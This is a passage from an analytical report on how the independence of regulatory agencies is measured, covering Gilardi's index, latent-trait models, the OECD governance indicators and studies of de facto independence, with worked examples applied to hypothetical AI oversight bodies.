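The result on appointments is the most surprising, because every index Hanretty and Koop knew of included them. They conclude that indices should drop the item. They found the same result in a later study of competition authorities in 30 OECD countries, *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016). For central banks, Adrian and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, since a governor chosen by the executive alone scores 0 under their all-or-nothing rule.

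A low discrimination parameter shows only that a provision is weakly associated with the others in existing agencies. Unlike pupils, who try to get every test question right, legislators do not try to make an agency as independent as possible. They bargain, and may give up one form of control because they have kept another.

Suppose parliaments agreed to long, protected terms for AI commissioners only where a minister appointed them. Ministerial appointment would then go with strong protection in the data, so an item that scores appointment by someone other than a minister as more independent would have a negative discrimination parameter. Taking the power to appoint away from the minister could still make every one of those commissions more independent.

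*What Makes an Agency Independent?* (Selin, 2013) estimated a latent-variable model from 50 legal features of 321 US federal agencies and bureaus. Legal scholars had argued that chairs are less independent when the president picks them from among an agency's members. In Selin's data, agencies where the president has this power tended to be more independent, perhaps because Congress grants it mainly over agencies that are otherwise very independent.

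A requirement to get outside approval before carrying out a policy was also associated with more independence, though needing permission does not itself make an agency freer. Selin suggests that Congress uses such requirements to keep itself informed about agencies it has otherwise insulated.

In Hanretty and Koop's survey, ministers, governments, heads of state and parliaments, alone or together, appointed about 83 percent of agency heads, so the item on who appoints the head mostly compares one kind of politician with another. The results give good reason to doubt that a head chosen by parliament is more independent than one chosen by the government, but they are much weaker evidence about whether taking politicians out of the choice makes a head more independent.

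Hanretty and Koop accept that theory could justify keeping an item that performs badly, but they think too little is known about independence to make that judgement. Yet their own definition of political independence gives a reason to keep items about appointments. They define it as the degree to which an agency makes day-to-day decisions without interference from politicians or regard for politicians' preferences. A minister who appoints a loyal ally may never need to interfere, because the ally already shares the minister's preferences. Hanretty and Koop do accept that appointments may affect independence in practice.

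A good compromise would be to report the appointing authority separately and leave it out of the average. The case for dropping exclusive competence is stronger because, regardless of the data, it concerns an agency's powers rather than its independence.

Independence may also have more than one dimension. Hanretty and Koop modelled it as a single trait, while Selin used two: limits on politicians' choice of an agency's leaders, and limits on their power to review its policies. The Federal Reserve scored 1.87 on the first and 3.82 on the second. A single score would hide that the White House drug policy office was slightly above average on leadership (0.28) but had less freedom over policy than almost any other agency (−0.73).

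Selin's model also included features that Gilardi's index lacks, such as quorum rules, which were strongly associated with independent leadership. Researchers can use a latent-trait model to find items that fit badly with the others, but not to find relevant items they left out.

### Too few AI bodies for a model of their own

AI oversight bodies alone would provide too little data to estimate such a model reliably. Gilardi's 21 items would need 21 discrimination parameters and 57 cut-off points, including each item's constant. Ten AI bodies would supply at most 210 answers to estimate these 78 parameters and the independence of each body. Many of the answers would also be identical, and an item on which every body gives the same answer cannot distinguish between them.

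Even a few dozen cases can be too few. The 2016 study had 46 cases, because Koop and Hanretty counted an authority again whenever its design changed. Most of its discrimination parameters were between 0 and 1.3, but the one for having any rule on dismissing the head was 225.5. An estimate that large usually means the item split a small sample almost perfectly, and the estimate should not be used as a weight.

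A researcher could instead use parameters estimated from a large sample of ordinary regulators to place each AI body on the same scale. Some samples are larger than Hanretty and Koop's, such as the 799 agencies in 115 countries described in *Agency proliferation and the globalization of the regulatory state* (2018). But the method works only if a provision is as good a sign of independence in an AI body as in a telecoms regulator, and there are too few AI bodies to test this.

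The assumption probably fails for a safety institute inside a ministry. Hanretty and Koop studied only bodies that are not subordinate to elected politicians. In the 2016 study, they excluded competition authorities within ministries because they considered lacking independence different from being the least independent of the independent agencies. By that reasoning, a body inside a ministry should have no score, rather than the zero that Gilardi gives to ministries.

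For AI bodies that stand apart from ministries, the practical option is to keep a simple average but leave out the items that failed. For the invented AI commission, this changes the result considerably. Without the four items, and with equal weights for the remaining groups, the calculation is:

- Head: (0.60 + 0.67 + 1 + 0.50 + 1) ÷ 5 = 0.754
- Board: the same five scores, so 0.754
- Relations: (1 + 0.67 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.890
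- Finance and organisation: 0.668, as before

The average of the remaining items is 0.77, compared with 0.60 on the full index. The commission's law is the same in both cases, and about half of the increase comes from dropping competence alone. The new figure is not comparable with Gilardi's averages for other agencies, which include the dropped items. It is still an equally weighted average, so it corrects only some of the five faults.

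When a statute doesn't answer some of the index's questions, a range is better than a single score. Suppose the commission's statute did not mention dismissal, other government posts or renewal for either the head or the board. The full index would be 0.46 if all six missing answers got the lowest score and 0.66 if they got the highest. That gap of 0.20 is larger than the standard deviation of 0.14 among Gilardi's 83 separate agencies, so a ranking of AI bodies with short statutes could depend mostly on how the coder scores missing answers.

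## The OECD's questionnaires on the governance of regulators

The OECD's Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators score regulators on independence, accountability and scope of action. The scores for the 2013, 2018 and 2023 rounds are based on officials' answers to a long questionnaire about how regulators work, whereas a coder who works only from statutes has to guess what a missing rule means. A government that wanted an official score for its AI regulator might well start with these indicators, because many governments already give the OECD this information about their energy and telecoms regulators.

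### From principles to scores

The scores show how closely a regulator follows the OECD's own advice, which it published in 2014 as its Best Practice Principles for the governance of regulators. Koske, Naru and colleagues (2016), who describe the first round in *Regulatory Management Practices in OECD Countries*, list seven principles:

- Role clarity: the law sets out the regulator's objectives and powers, and the objectives do not conflict.
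- Preventing undue influence: the regulator decides impartially, free of improper pressure from government or industry.
- Governing body: the form of its leadership suits its work and guards against conflicts of interest.
- Accountability and transparency: it answers to ministers and the legislature, to the companies it regulates and to the public, and people can appeal against its decisions.
- Engagement: it regularly consults the companies and citizens its rules affect.
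- Funding: the amount and source of its money do not influence its decisions.
- Performance evaluation: it measures the effects of its own decisions.

The independence score draws mostly on the principles about undue influence and the governing body, plus one question about funding. The accountability score draws on role clarity, accountability, engagement and performance evaluation. Scope of action covers the regulator's powers.

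All the questions are closed, so officials choose from a fixed list of answers. The 2013 round had just over 50 questions for each sector. The OECD scored each answer from 0 (best practice) to 6, then averaged the scores.

The OECD's *The governance of sector regulators*, which presents the 2018 round, explains that the OECD weights questions equally to avoid imposing judgements about which ones matter most. But the 2013 tables apply equal weights separately at each level. A topic with one question counts as much as a topic with seven, so the lone question has seven times the weight of each question in the larger topic. Gilardi's index has the same problem with its single item on competence.

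### One question worth two points

The independence score for 2013 gives equal weight to staff, budget and instructions from the executive. The table shows the published scores and the most each question can change the total, given the weights.

| Part | Question | Scores (0 best, 6 worst) | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Can the government give guidance on long-term strategy? | yes, but it must publish it 0; no 6; yes, without publishing it 6 | 0.17 |
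| | Can it give instructions on the work programme? | no 0; yes, but it must publish them 3; yes, without publishing them 6 | 0.17 |
| | On individual cases? | same scores | 0.17 |
| | On appeals? | same scores | 0.17 |
| | Who, other than a court, can overturn decisions? | nobody 0; a specialised body 3; the government, with qualifications 4.5; the government, unconditionally 6 | 0.67 |
| | Does the law state the regulator's independence? | yes 0; no 6 | 0.67 |
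| Staff | How does it recruit most of its staff? | open competition 0; secondment from government 6 | 0.29 |
| | Who appoints the head or board? | parliament 0; two or more government bodies 3; one government body 6 | 0.29 |
| | Are there limits on leaders' previous jobs? | yes 0; no 6 | 0.29 |
| | Can leaders hold other posts in government or the industry? | no 0; with consent 3; yes 6 | 0.29 |
| | How can leaders lose office? | through a court 0; by decision of parliament 3; by decision of the government 6 | 0.29 |
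| | Can leaders take such jobs afterwards? | with consent or after a delay 0; never 3; freely 6 | 0.29 |
| | How long is the term? | over 5 years, or 3 to 5 years and not renewable 0; under 3 years, or 3 to 5 years and renewable 6 | 0.29 |
| Budget | Does one source supply more than 70 percent of the money? | no 0; yes 6 | 2.00 |

The budget question can change the score by two points out of six, twelve times as much as the question of whether a minister can secretly tell the regulator how to decide an individual case. An order to an AI safety institute to drop an awkward test result would be an instruction of this kind, and the power to give one would worsen the institute's score by only 0.17 points.

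The 70 percent threshold also means that a regulator that gets 71 percent of its money from the state scores two points worse than one that gets 69 percent. Most regulators were above the threshold in 2013. Koske and colleagues name only a few exceptions, including Germany's Federal Network Agency, which regulates electricity, gas and telecoms and had the best independence score in all three sectors. Its head is a government appointee with a renewable five-year term, and both of those features get the worst score in the table. Together they worsened the agency's score by 0.57 points, but its mixed funding improved it by more than that.

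Mexico's 2013 energy reform shows that the budget question can affect a regulator's score more than the questions on terms and appointments. The reform replaced five-year renewable terms for the energy regulator's commissioners with seven-year terms, gave the Senate the power to appoint them, and added money from industry to a budget that had come only from the government. On the 2013 scale, the longer terms and the new appointment rule would together improve the score by 0.57 points. The new funding would improve it by another two points, provided that neither source supplied more than 70 percent of the budget.

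The OECD treats financial dependence on industry and on the state as equally bad, whereas Gilardi's index gives a higher score for full reliance on industry fees. Several of the OECD's questions about staff cover independence from industry as well as from politicians. In 2013, only 27 percent of regulators had limits on where their leaders could have worked before, and 37 percent let them take any job in government or the industry afterwards.

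Two of the scoring rules look odd. A regulator that takes no guidance on long-term strategy gets the worst score on that question, the same as one that takes guidance in secret, because the OECD thinks elected politicians should set broad priorities openly. A lifelong ban on jobs in the industry scores worse than a cooling-off period, which fits the OECD's concern that regulators must still be able to attract experts. Both rules are defensible, but someone who thought ministers should have no say in an AI safety body's strategy would reverse the first.

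The invented AI commission shows how much the choice of index matters. Its law says nothing about several of the OECD's questions, so suppose that the minister cannot instruct it on anything, that it recruits by open competition, and that its leaders cannot hold industry posts while in office but face no limits before or afterwards. This is a calculation from the 2013 table, not an OECD score:

- Instructions: the four questions on guidance average (6 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 1.5, and the other two score 0, so (1.5 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.5
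- Staff: (0 + 6 + 6 + 0 + 6 + 6 + 6) ÷ 7 = 4.29
- Budget: 6, because the state supplies all the money

The average is 3.6, which is worse than the midpoint. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, that is 0.40, compared with 0.60 on Gilardi's index. If the commission got half its money from AI companies, its OECD score would improve from 3.6 to 1.6.

The dismissal question covers only who can remove the leaders, not the permitted grounds. The commission gets the worst score because the minister makes the decision, even though the minister cannot dismiss anyone over policy. A ruling like *Trump v. Slaughter* would therefore leave the score unchanged.

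### Accountability and scope of action

The 2013 accountability score is simpler. It averages nine equally weighted questions, each worth up to 0.67 points.

| Question | Best answer (0) | Worst answer (6) |
|---|---|---|
| To whom is the regulator directly accountable? | parliament | the government or industry representatives |
| Does the law define its duties, or does someone publish them? | yes | no |
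| Must it submit proposed regulations to another body for approval? | no | yes, to the government |
| Who hears the final appeal against its decisions? | a court | the regulator itself |
| Must it report regularly on its activities, and is the report online? | yes | no |
| Does it collect seven kinds of performance information? | all of them | none |
| Is that information online? | yes | no |
| Are its running costs public? | yes | no |
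| Must it publish its decisions, hold consultations, and publish an activity report and a forward plan? | all four | none |

Only the questions about direct accountability and final appeals identify a forum that can judge the regulator, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires. Five of the nine questions are mainly about collecting or publishing information, so a regulator can score well by being transparent without being very accountable.

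Suppose one regulator publishes everything but answers only to a minister and hears its own appeals. It gets the worst score on two questions and the best on seven, for a score of 12 ÷ 9 = 1.33. A second regulator answers to parliament and the courts but does none of the reporting, collecting or publishing, so it gets a worse score of 30 ÷ 9 = 3.33. Parliament would have to work hard to find out what the second regulator was doing, but that regulator still has the stronger claim to be accountable in Bovens's sense.

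Some of the information may also be poor. Koske and colleagues report that few regulators in OECD discussions were confident that their performance data were robust. Yet collecting such data and publishing them online are together worth up to 1.33 points. An annual activity report is worth 0.83 points in total because it counts twice, as its own question and as a quarter of the last question.

The question about approval of new regulations belongs under independence, but the OECD scores it under accountability. A regulator that needs the government's permission to make rules gets a worse accountability score than one that needs no one's permission. Leaving prior approval out of the accountability score would be reasonable, but giving credit for freedom from it builds some independence into that score. This is a reason for caution about the OECD's finding that independence and accountability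 scores tend to rise together.

The scope-of-action score is the average of the scores on 13 questions. One covers the regulator's legal status, another its power to demand information from companies, and the remaining 11 cover activities such as issuing licences, setting prices, writing standards, settling disputes and imposing penalties. For nearly all of these activities, a regulator scores 0 if it acts alone, 3 if it acts with another body and 6 if it has no role.

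The OECD also mixes independence with powers in its question on legal status, where a ministry department gets the worst score regardless of its powers. Koske and colleagues found that ministerial regulators in telecoms and transport nearly always carried out more regulatory activities than independent ones did, so this question makes some of the most powerful regulators look less powerful.

The activities in the questionnaire are those of a utility regulator. An AI regulator doesn't set electricity prices or need to research costs in order to set them, and these two questions alone would worsen its score by 0.92 points. None of the 13 questions covers the power to test a product before it goes on sale, which is the most important power for a body evaluating AI models.

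In 2013 the OECD also averaged the three scores into one overall score for each sector. A regulator that lost independence but gained powers could therefore appear as well governed as before. Telecoms had the best overall average, 1.91, and ports the worst, 2.96.

The OECD based the three scores on its principles, not on patterns in the answers. Researchers at Université Paris Dauphine, whose work the OECD summarises, grouped the answers by how they correlate and found four dimensions: independence from government, scrutiny of the regulator, its ability to monitor the market and its ability to monitor companies. They also report a preliminary link between scrutiny and energy prices.

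### Three rounds and a reversed scale

| Round | Coverage | Sectors | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 33 OECD countries | electricity, gas, telecoms, rail, airports, ports | 0 |
| 2018 | 130 regulators in 38 countries, later 163 in 47 | energy, e-communications, rail, air transport, water | 0 |
| 2023 | 149 regulators in 42 countries | the same five as in 2018 | 6 |

The first round covered only what the law required. Koske and colleagues acknowledge that this penalises countries where regulators follow good practice without a legal duty to do so. Australia scored below the OECD average in every sector, although its competition regulator gives reasons for its decisions, consults widely and regularly appears before parliamentary committees. Koske and colleagues attribute these low scores to Australia's reliance on established practice instead of formal rules.

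For the 2018 round, the OECD revised the questionnaire with the help of its Network of Economic Regulators, a forum of senior officials from regulators around the world. According to the OECD, the independence questions are now meant to measure some aspects of de facto independence. For example, officials reported whether an independent panel helped select the regulator's leaders, which was the case for 44 percent of regulators. Other questions covered whether the regulator presented its activity report to parliament in person, and whether it published draft decisions for comment even when it didn't have to.

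The new questions also filled two of the gaps in the 2013 table. The OECD found that governments could dismiss the leaders of most regulators, but usually only on defined grounds. It also asked who set the level of any industry fees and who proposed and discussed any state budget, instead of asking outright where the money came from. These questions are closer to the real issue, which is whether someone can punish a regulator by cutting its income. About half of the regulators funded by fees set the level themselves.

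A regulator's 2013 and 2018 scores are not comparable because the two questionnaires had different questions and covered different sectors. A change in score could come from a new law or from a new question.

Van Langen, Prieto La Noire and colleagues (2025) analyse the latest round in *The 2023 Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators*. In OECD countries, the average independence score rose from 4.11 in 2018 to 4.14 in 2023, and the average accountability score from 4.29 to 4.44. The OECD calls both changes improvements, although on the scale it used in 2018, higher scores meant worse governance.

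The sector scores confirm that the OECD has reversed the scale. When it first published the 2018 data, it reported that air transport regulators followed fewer of its recommended accountability practices than energy and e-communications regulators, which had lower and therefore better scores. In the new figures, air transport has a 2018 accountability score of 3.74, below the average of 4.29, which makes sense only if 6 is now the best score. If the OECD simply subtracted the old scores from 6, the 2018 average for independence would have been 1.89 on the original scale. Comparing publications from different rounds therefore requires checking the direction of the scale, since a score of 4.4 is fairly good on the new scale but fairly bad on the old one.

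Percentage changes in these scores mean little because they depend on which way the scale runs. The OECD describes the rise in accountability as 3 percent, but on the old, reversed scale the same change would be a fall from 1.71 to 1.56, or about 9 percent.

Average independence scores have hardly changed. They stayed the same in energy (4.36) and water (4.39), and rose from 4.24 to 4.30 in e-communications, from 4.05 to 4.10 in rail and from 3.67 to 3.70 in air transport. On the 2013 weights, an average gain of 0.03 would result if about one regulator in ten went from the worst to the best answer on a single staff question. Accountability improved most in air transport, where the score rose to 4.01.

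### The regulators that the OECD leaves out

All three rounds cover economic regulators, which set prices or try to make markets work better in sectors such as energy and telecoms. Koske and colleagues state that the 2013 round excluded regulators dealing only with health, safety or the environment. The indicators therefore include no average for these regulators, which would be the most useful comparison for AI safety bodies.

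The available OECD averages are a high standard for comparison. Gilardi found that utility regulators were much more independent than social regulators, and EU law now requires member states to have independent regulators for energy and rail. In the 2018 round, 87 percent of energy regulators in OECD countries were legally independent bodies. An AI safety body could score far below these regulators and still be typical of those that protect people from dangerous products.

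A country's record in other sectors is also a poor predictor of how independent its AI regulator will be. Koske and colleagues report that countries with good scores in one sector also tend to do well in others, but most of the correlations between sectors are weak. The correlation between electricity and gas is 0.71, largely because the same agency often regulates both. The correlation is only 0.05 between electricity and telecoms, and −0.14 between telecoms and ports.

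The United States was the only OECD member missing from the 2013 round. The OECD also describes the 2018 indicators as covering every member except the US, but its extended dataset of 163 regulators includes American ones. For water, which American states regulate, it uses the commissions of New York and Texas. These data therefore cover the United States, home to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, much less fully than most European countries.

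### Officials grading themselves

The OECD relies for its data on people who know the regulator but have an interest in how it looks. In 2013 it sent the questionnaire to governments, then had officials from those governments check the data at least three times. Delegates from its committee on regulatory policy and from the regulators' network checked the data again. In 2018 governments and regulators supplied answers, and OECD staff reviewed them. For its related 2023 survey of product market rules, the OECD asked countries to support their answers with legal references.

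These checks should catch most mistakes about the law. Hanretty and Koop's check of survey answers against statutes was also reassuring, but they had played down their interest in independence. The OECD's respondents know it will score their answers against published principles and compare countries.

Some regulators do give unflattering answers. In the 2018 round, about 40 percent of air transport regulators reported that the government gave them guidance on individual cases and appeals. More than half of the 12 energy regulators the OECD surveyed in French-speaking African countries reported that the government could direct them on individual decisions, although 83 percent were legally independent authorities. Officials are willing to report formal powers that make their agency look weak, but they may be less willing to report a minister's phone call, and might not even think of such a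 call as "guidance".

Asking about practice is therefore better than reading statutes, but the answers are weak evidence of de facto independence. The OECD seems to recognise that a score can miss important constraints. Below its chart of independence scores, it added a note that Spain's competition and markets regulator needs ministries' approval for essential decisions about hiring permanent staff and spending its budget.

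Missing answers were a bigger problem in 2013 than later. Japan answered only 35 percent of the questions and Canada 58 percent. The OECD calculated a sector's score if at least two-thirds of the data were available. If a country had no score for a sector, its chart showed the average of the other countries, marked with dashes. This made countries with large gaps look more typical than the evidence justified. In 2018, reviewers made sure that every question had an answer.

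*Building Independent and Accountable Regulators* (2022), an article by OECD staff in The Regulatory Review, describes the indicators as providing "an objective basis" for assessing regulators. They are objective only in that the same answer always earns the same points. Deciding which answers earn points is a judgement, and regulators helped to make it, since their network worked on both the principles and the questions. A good score shows that a regulator follows the OECD's advice, but not whether following it makes the regulator harder to influence.

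### The OECD's map of AI rules

The OECD has also begun to compare how governments regulate AI. In *A mapping tool for digital regulatory frameworks*, Sarliève, Drummond and colleagues (2025) describe a tool they built to find gaps in the regulation of digital technologies. They tried it on 13 "whole-of-government" efforts to regulate AI, which apply across government instead of to a single sector.

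The tool maps a country's regulatory framework, while the regulator indicators score individual agencies. The OECD's *Regulating for the future* summarises an earlier stage of the work, which covered 14 proposals from OECD and G20 countries. Most of the proposals combined strict rules for high-risk AI with principles, voluntary measures and self-regulation for other systems. Many also provided for later evaluation and for cooperation with other countries.

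The OECD found that governments were relying on a mix of public and private bodies for enforcement. It interpreted this as a sign that they were converging on self-regulation, including AI companies' management of their own risks. Neither this summary nor the abstract of the 2025 paper mentions a score for the enforcement bodies' independence, so the pilot should not be read as evidence that any of them is independent.

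A mix of public and private enforcement is also hard to score with the existing indices. A company's internal risk team has no minister to appoint its head and no statute to protect its budget, and the main threat to its independence is the company itself. The OECD acknowledges that industry-led regulation has at times left the public poorly protected, and gives the example of X, formerly Twitter, which withdrew from the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in 2023. If companies do much of the checking, a high independence score for the public regulator would cover only part of the system.

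## Evidence of independence in practice

De facto independence matters most when an agency and a politician want different things. In December 2006 the Portuguese energy regulator proposed letting electricity network tariffs rise by up to 16 percent, but the government overruled it and capped the increase at 6 percent. The regulator's head resigned in protest. Ennser-Jedenastik's *Credibility vs. Control* recounts that the government dismissed him the same day to stop him from appearing before a parliamentary committee. Two weeks later it replaced him with a former junior minister from its own political camp.

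Johannsen, who compared energy regulators in eight countries, thought the best measure of real independence would be how such disagreements end. Restrepo Medina (2024) reports in *Caracterización y medición de la independencia de los reguladores* that this information is hard to collect by questionnaire. Most disagreements happen in private, and nobody keeps a list. Researchers have therefore used indirect evidence, such as assessments of individual agencies, the careers of their heads, and surveys about pressure.

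### Assessing agencies one at a time

Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, assessed 16 West European regulators of financial markets, competition and telecoms. Each got separate scores for its independence from politicians and from the companies it regulates. Gilardi and Maggetti list the indicators:

| From politicians | From regulated companies |
|---|---|
| People moving between the agency and politics | People moving between the agency and industry |
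| Frequency of contacts | Frequency of contacts |
| Politicians' influence on the budget | Whether the budget is adequate |
| Politicians' influence on internal organisation | Whether the internal organisation is adequate |
| Party ties in appointments | Other professional activities of the chair and board |
| How exposed the leadership is to political change | |
| Outside influence on regulation | Outside influence on regulation |

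Maggetti compared the results with formal independence by using fuzzy sets. In ordinary set theory, an agency either belongs to the set of independent agencies or does not. In a fuzzy set it can belong to a degree, from 0 (fully outside) to 1 (fully inside). This lets a researcher test two claims about the law:

- Formal independence is sufficient for de facto independence if no agency has a higher formal score than de facto score. An agency with 0.8 on paper and 0.3 in practice contradicts this claim.
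- Formal independence is necessary if no agency has a higher de facto score than formal score. An agency with 0.3 on paper and 0.8 in practice contradicts this one.

Maggetti found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority seemed more independent in practice than on paper. Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator had strong legal protection but were much less independent in practice.

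Despite this finding, a good statute could still improve an agency's chances of independence without guaranteeing it. Similarly, smoking makes lung cancer far more likely, even though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the disease.

Fuzzy sets can also handle combinations of causes. An agency's score for "A and B" is the lower of its two scores, and its score for "A or B" is the higher. Gilardi and Maggetti report two routes to independence from politicians. One is age, since older agencies tended to be more independent. The other is high formal independence combined with several veto players, who make it harder for politicians to act together against an agency. Suppose a new AI regulator scores 0.2 for age, 0.8 for formal independence and 0.7 for veto players. Its score for the second route is 0.7, the lower of 0.8 and 0.7. Its overall score is also 0.7, the higher of its scores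 for the two routes.

Independence from companies had a different source. The most independent regulators took an active part in European networks of regulators, which gave them expertise and allies. Gilardi and Maggetti also argue that an agency cannot serve both politicians and industry, so one that depends heavily on politicians should be fairly independent of industry. If they are right, a single score for de facto independence could be the same for a regulator that follows its minister and one that follows its industry.

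This method comes closest to what people mean by independence in practice, but it relies on judgement. Someone has to decide how much influence politicians had on a budget, and the best-informed people often work for the agency. Some indicators are also ambiguous. Frequent contact with companies may indicate capture, but AI evaluators can hardly test models without talking to the developers.

### What 16 cases can show

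Formal independence is only weakly associated with de facto independence from politicians. Gilardi and Maggetti estimate that one more point of formal independence goes with 0.37 more points of de facto independence. The standard error is 0.43, larger than the estimate, and formal independence accounts for only 5 percent of the variation in de facto independence.

*Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* compared Maggetti's scores with both measures of formal independence. The scores had a correlation of 0.23 with Gilardi's index and 0.34 with the revised latent-trait measure, which leaves out the four items that failed. Neither correlation is statistically significant. Hanretty and Koop treat the higher one as indirect support for dropping those items.

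This support is very weak. With 16 cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and these are only 0.34 for the revised measure and 0.23 for Gilardi's. The 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the published figures, run from about −0.19 to 0.71 for the revised measure and from −0.30 to 0.65 for Gilardi's. The difference between the two correlations is much smaller than the width of either interval.

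The same intervals do not justify concluding that the law is irrelevant, because they include both no relationship and a fairly strong one. If the true correlation were 0.34, a study of 16 agencies would find a significant result only about one time in four. An observed correlation of 0.34 would need about 34 agencies to be significant, and one of 0.23 would need more than 70.

### How long agency heads last

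Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, got a larger sample by using a cruder measure. They collected the dates of office of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in 17 West European countries, and used them to calculate two measures from earlier work on central banks. Turnover is 1 divided by the average number of years a head serves. Vulnerability is the share of changes of government followed within six months by a new agency head. They put both on a common scale, averaged them and subtracted the result from 1, so a higher score means more independence.

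For example, suppose an AI regulator has had four heads in 20 years, and a new head arrived soon after two of the six changes of government:

- Turnover: the average head served 5 years, so 1 ÷ 5 = 0.20. The sample's mean is 0.19 and its standard deviation 0.12, so this is (0.20 − 0.19) ÷ 0.12 = 0.08 standard deviations above the mean.
- Vulnerability: 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33. The mean is 0.09 and the standard deviation 0.14, so this is (0.33 − 0.09) ÷ 0.14 = 1.71 standard deviations above the mean.
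- Independence: 1 − (0.08 + 1.71) ÷ 2 = 0.10

The average agency scores 1 and the standard deviation is 0.82, so this regulator would be more than one standard deviation below average.

Hanretty and Koop found that formal independence did predict this measure, though modestly, once they allowed for other differences between countries. In their full model, raising formal independence by one standard deviation raises the score by about 0.25. Raising the rule of law by one standard deviation, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, raises the score by about 0.56. For the Greek financial regulator to become as independent as the German one, Greece would need to match Norway on the rule of law and give the regulator one of the strongest statutes in the sample.

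Without those controls, the correlation between formal independence and the combined measure is only 0.03. One likely reason is that countries with many veto players give their regulators less formal independence, as Gilardi found, but also interfere with them less. These two patterns would cancel out in a simple correlation, so it is reasonable to control for veto players. But the conclusion that the law matters then depends on the statistical model being right.

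The result also depends on counting new heads within six months of a change of government, and there is no theoretical reason to prefer six months to nine. When Hanretty and Koop used nine or 12 months instead, the effect of formal independence was no longer significant even at the 10 percent level.

Chance could produce much of the vulnerability score. If heads left at random times at the average rate of 0.19 a year, about 9 percent of changes of government would be followed by a new head within six months. The actual average is also 9 percent. Hanretty and Koop count every election as a new government, even if the same party wins, which probably dilutes any political effect. Governments clearly did replace some heads, as when a new Greek government replaced the financial regulator's whole board in 2004. But one departure after an election is weak evidence about a particular agency's independence.

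Part of the link between legal independence and turnover also arises because the legal measure counts the head's term and protection from dismissal, and a head with a long, protected term will usually stay longer. Hanretty and Koop reply that only a few of their formal items concern the appointment and dismissal of heads. These items are few, but those on the head's term, renewal and dismissal have roughly a fifth of the total weight.

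None of this can yet be applied to AI safety institutes, because their records are too short for an average term or a count of changes of government to mean much.

### Who gets the job

Turnover rates don't distinguish between replacing an agency head with a neutral expert and replacing one with an ally. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik 2015) instead examines whom governments appointed, covering about 700 heads, deputies and board members at more than 100 regulators in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013. Ennser-Jedenastik counted appointees as having party ties if they had held political office, stood for election, worked for a party politician or belonged to a party. In a handful of cases, the evidence was a press report that the person was close to a party.

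Appointees to more independent agencies were more likely to have ties to a governing party. When appointees were divided into fifths by their agency's independence, the share with such ties was 14 percent in the least independent agencies, 20 to 22 percent in the three middle groups, and 35 percent in the most independent agencies. The pattern held after allowing for differences between countries, which were large. Half of the Austrian appointees had ties to a governing party, compared with none of the Danish or Finnish ones. With other factors held at typical values, the predicted chance that an appointee had such ties rose from 3 percent at the bottom of the independence scale to 26 percent at the top of the observed range.

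Ennser-Jedenastik suggests that politicians who cannot give an agency orders try to compensate by choosing who runs it. The odds of a political appointment were almost three times as high for an agency's head as for its other leaders, which fits this explanation. If it is correct, a strong statute that gives the head of an AI regulator a long, protected term would partly undermine itself, because it would also make the job more valuable to a party that wanted to influence the regulator.

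*Credibility vs. Control* provides less clear evidence. It covers only agency heads, following about 300 of them at 100 regulators between 2000 and 2013. Government allies made up 20 percent of heads in agencies with low independence, 29 percent in the middle group and 23 percent in agencies with high independence. Ennser-Jedenastik concluded that governments did not use appointments on a large scale to compensate for lost control. The larger study's results may differ because that study also includes deputies and board members, or because it includes earlier years. The idea that politicians compensate in this way is plausible but far from settled.

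*Credibility vs. Control* gives better evidence that legal protection works after the appointment. Heads with ties to an opposition party were more likely than others to lose office early, mostly in agencies with weaker protection. In an agency of average independence, their risk was 3.8 times that of a head without party ties after one year, 2.3 times after two years and 1.7 times after three. In highly independent agencies, the higher risk disappeared. However, the sample was small, with only 25 opposition-linked heads in the group for which the higher risk was still clear after two years.

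The same study found that heads of more independent agencies were at greater risk of removal early in their terms, and were safer only after about six and a half years. Average term length does not show this pattern, which complicates the use of turnover as a measure. Ennser-Jedenastik suggests that highly independent agencies may attract more political and media attention when a new head arrives.

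Party ties are usually public, so other researchers can check them more easily than a judgement about influence. But some ties never become public, and those that do show only a person's background, not how they act in office. A former party official may defy the party once in office, and a civil servant without party ties may do whatever the minister wants.

### Asking agencies about pressure

Surveys can pick up pressure that leaves no trace in personnel records. The best recent example concerns national audit offices, which check how governments spend public money. They are a useful comparison for AI safety institutes because their main work is to examine and report. IDI's *Global SAI Stocktaking Report 2023* (2023), from a body that supports these offices, draws on answers from 166 of them:

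| Question | Share of offices |
|---|---|
| The law protects the head's position | 80% |
| The head experienced undue interference from the government, 2021–2023 | 10% |
| The government interfered with the budget | 44% |
| Severe interference in choosing what to audit | 15% |
| Severe obstruction in submitting reports | 16% |
| No freedom to publish reports | 14% |

Governments interfered with budgets more than four times as often as with agency heads. They cut proposed budgets, held back payments or released money late. A researcher who looked only at whether agency heads kept their jobs would miss most of this interference. An AI safety institute could have a director whose job is secure and still lose the money for testing the government doesn't want.

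The survey also supports Hanretty and Koop's finding about the rule of law. In fragile states, 56 percent of offices said they were free to plan and carry out audits, compared with 80 percent elsewhere. Even where the law protected the head of an office, the office had few ways to resist government interference, since only 43 percent of offices could legally challenge it in a supreme court or similar body.

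These figures are probably too low, because an office under heavy pressure has good reason not to report it. The survey's terms are also open to interpretation, so one office head may regard a budget cut as interference while another sees it as part of an austerity programme affecting every public body.

The OECD's survey of 48 regulators about their independence in practice has the same weakness and a smaller sample. According to Restrepo Medina's summary of the OECD's practical guidance on protecting independence, de facto independence depends on clear roles, transparency and accountability, secure finances, independent leaders and a staff culture of independence. None of the personnel studies covers staff culture, although staff write the first draft of most decisions. Staff culture may be especially important in a technical body, where an evaluator can decide not to write a test even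 if no minister is likely to read the code.

### Comparing rules with practice

A ranking tool for European media regulators has both formal and practical indicators for each of five areas: status and powers, financial autonomy, the autonomy of decision makers, knowledge, and accountability and transparency. Users can therefore see where a regulator's practice falls short of the law. For example, if the law guaranteed a regulator's budget but the government regularly paid it late, the gap would be in financial autonomy, and a longer term for the chair would not fix it.

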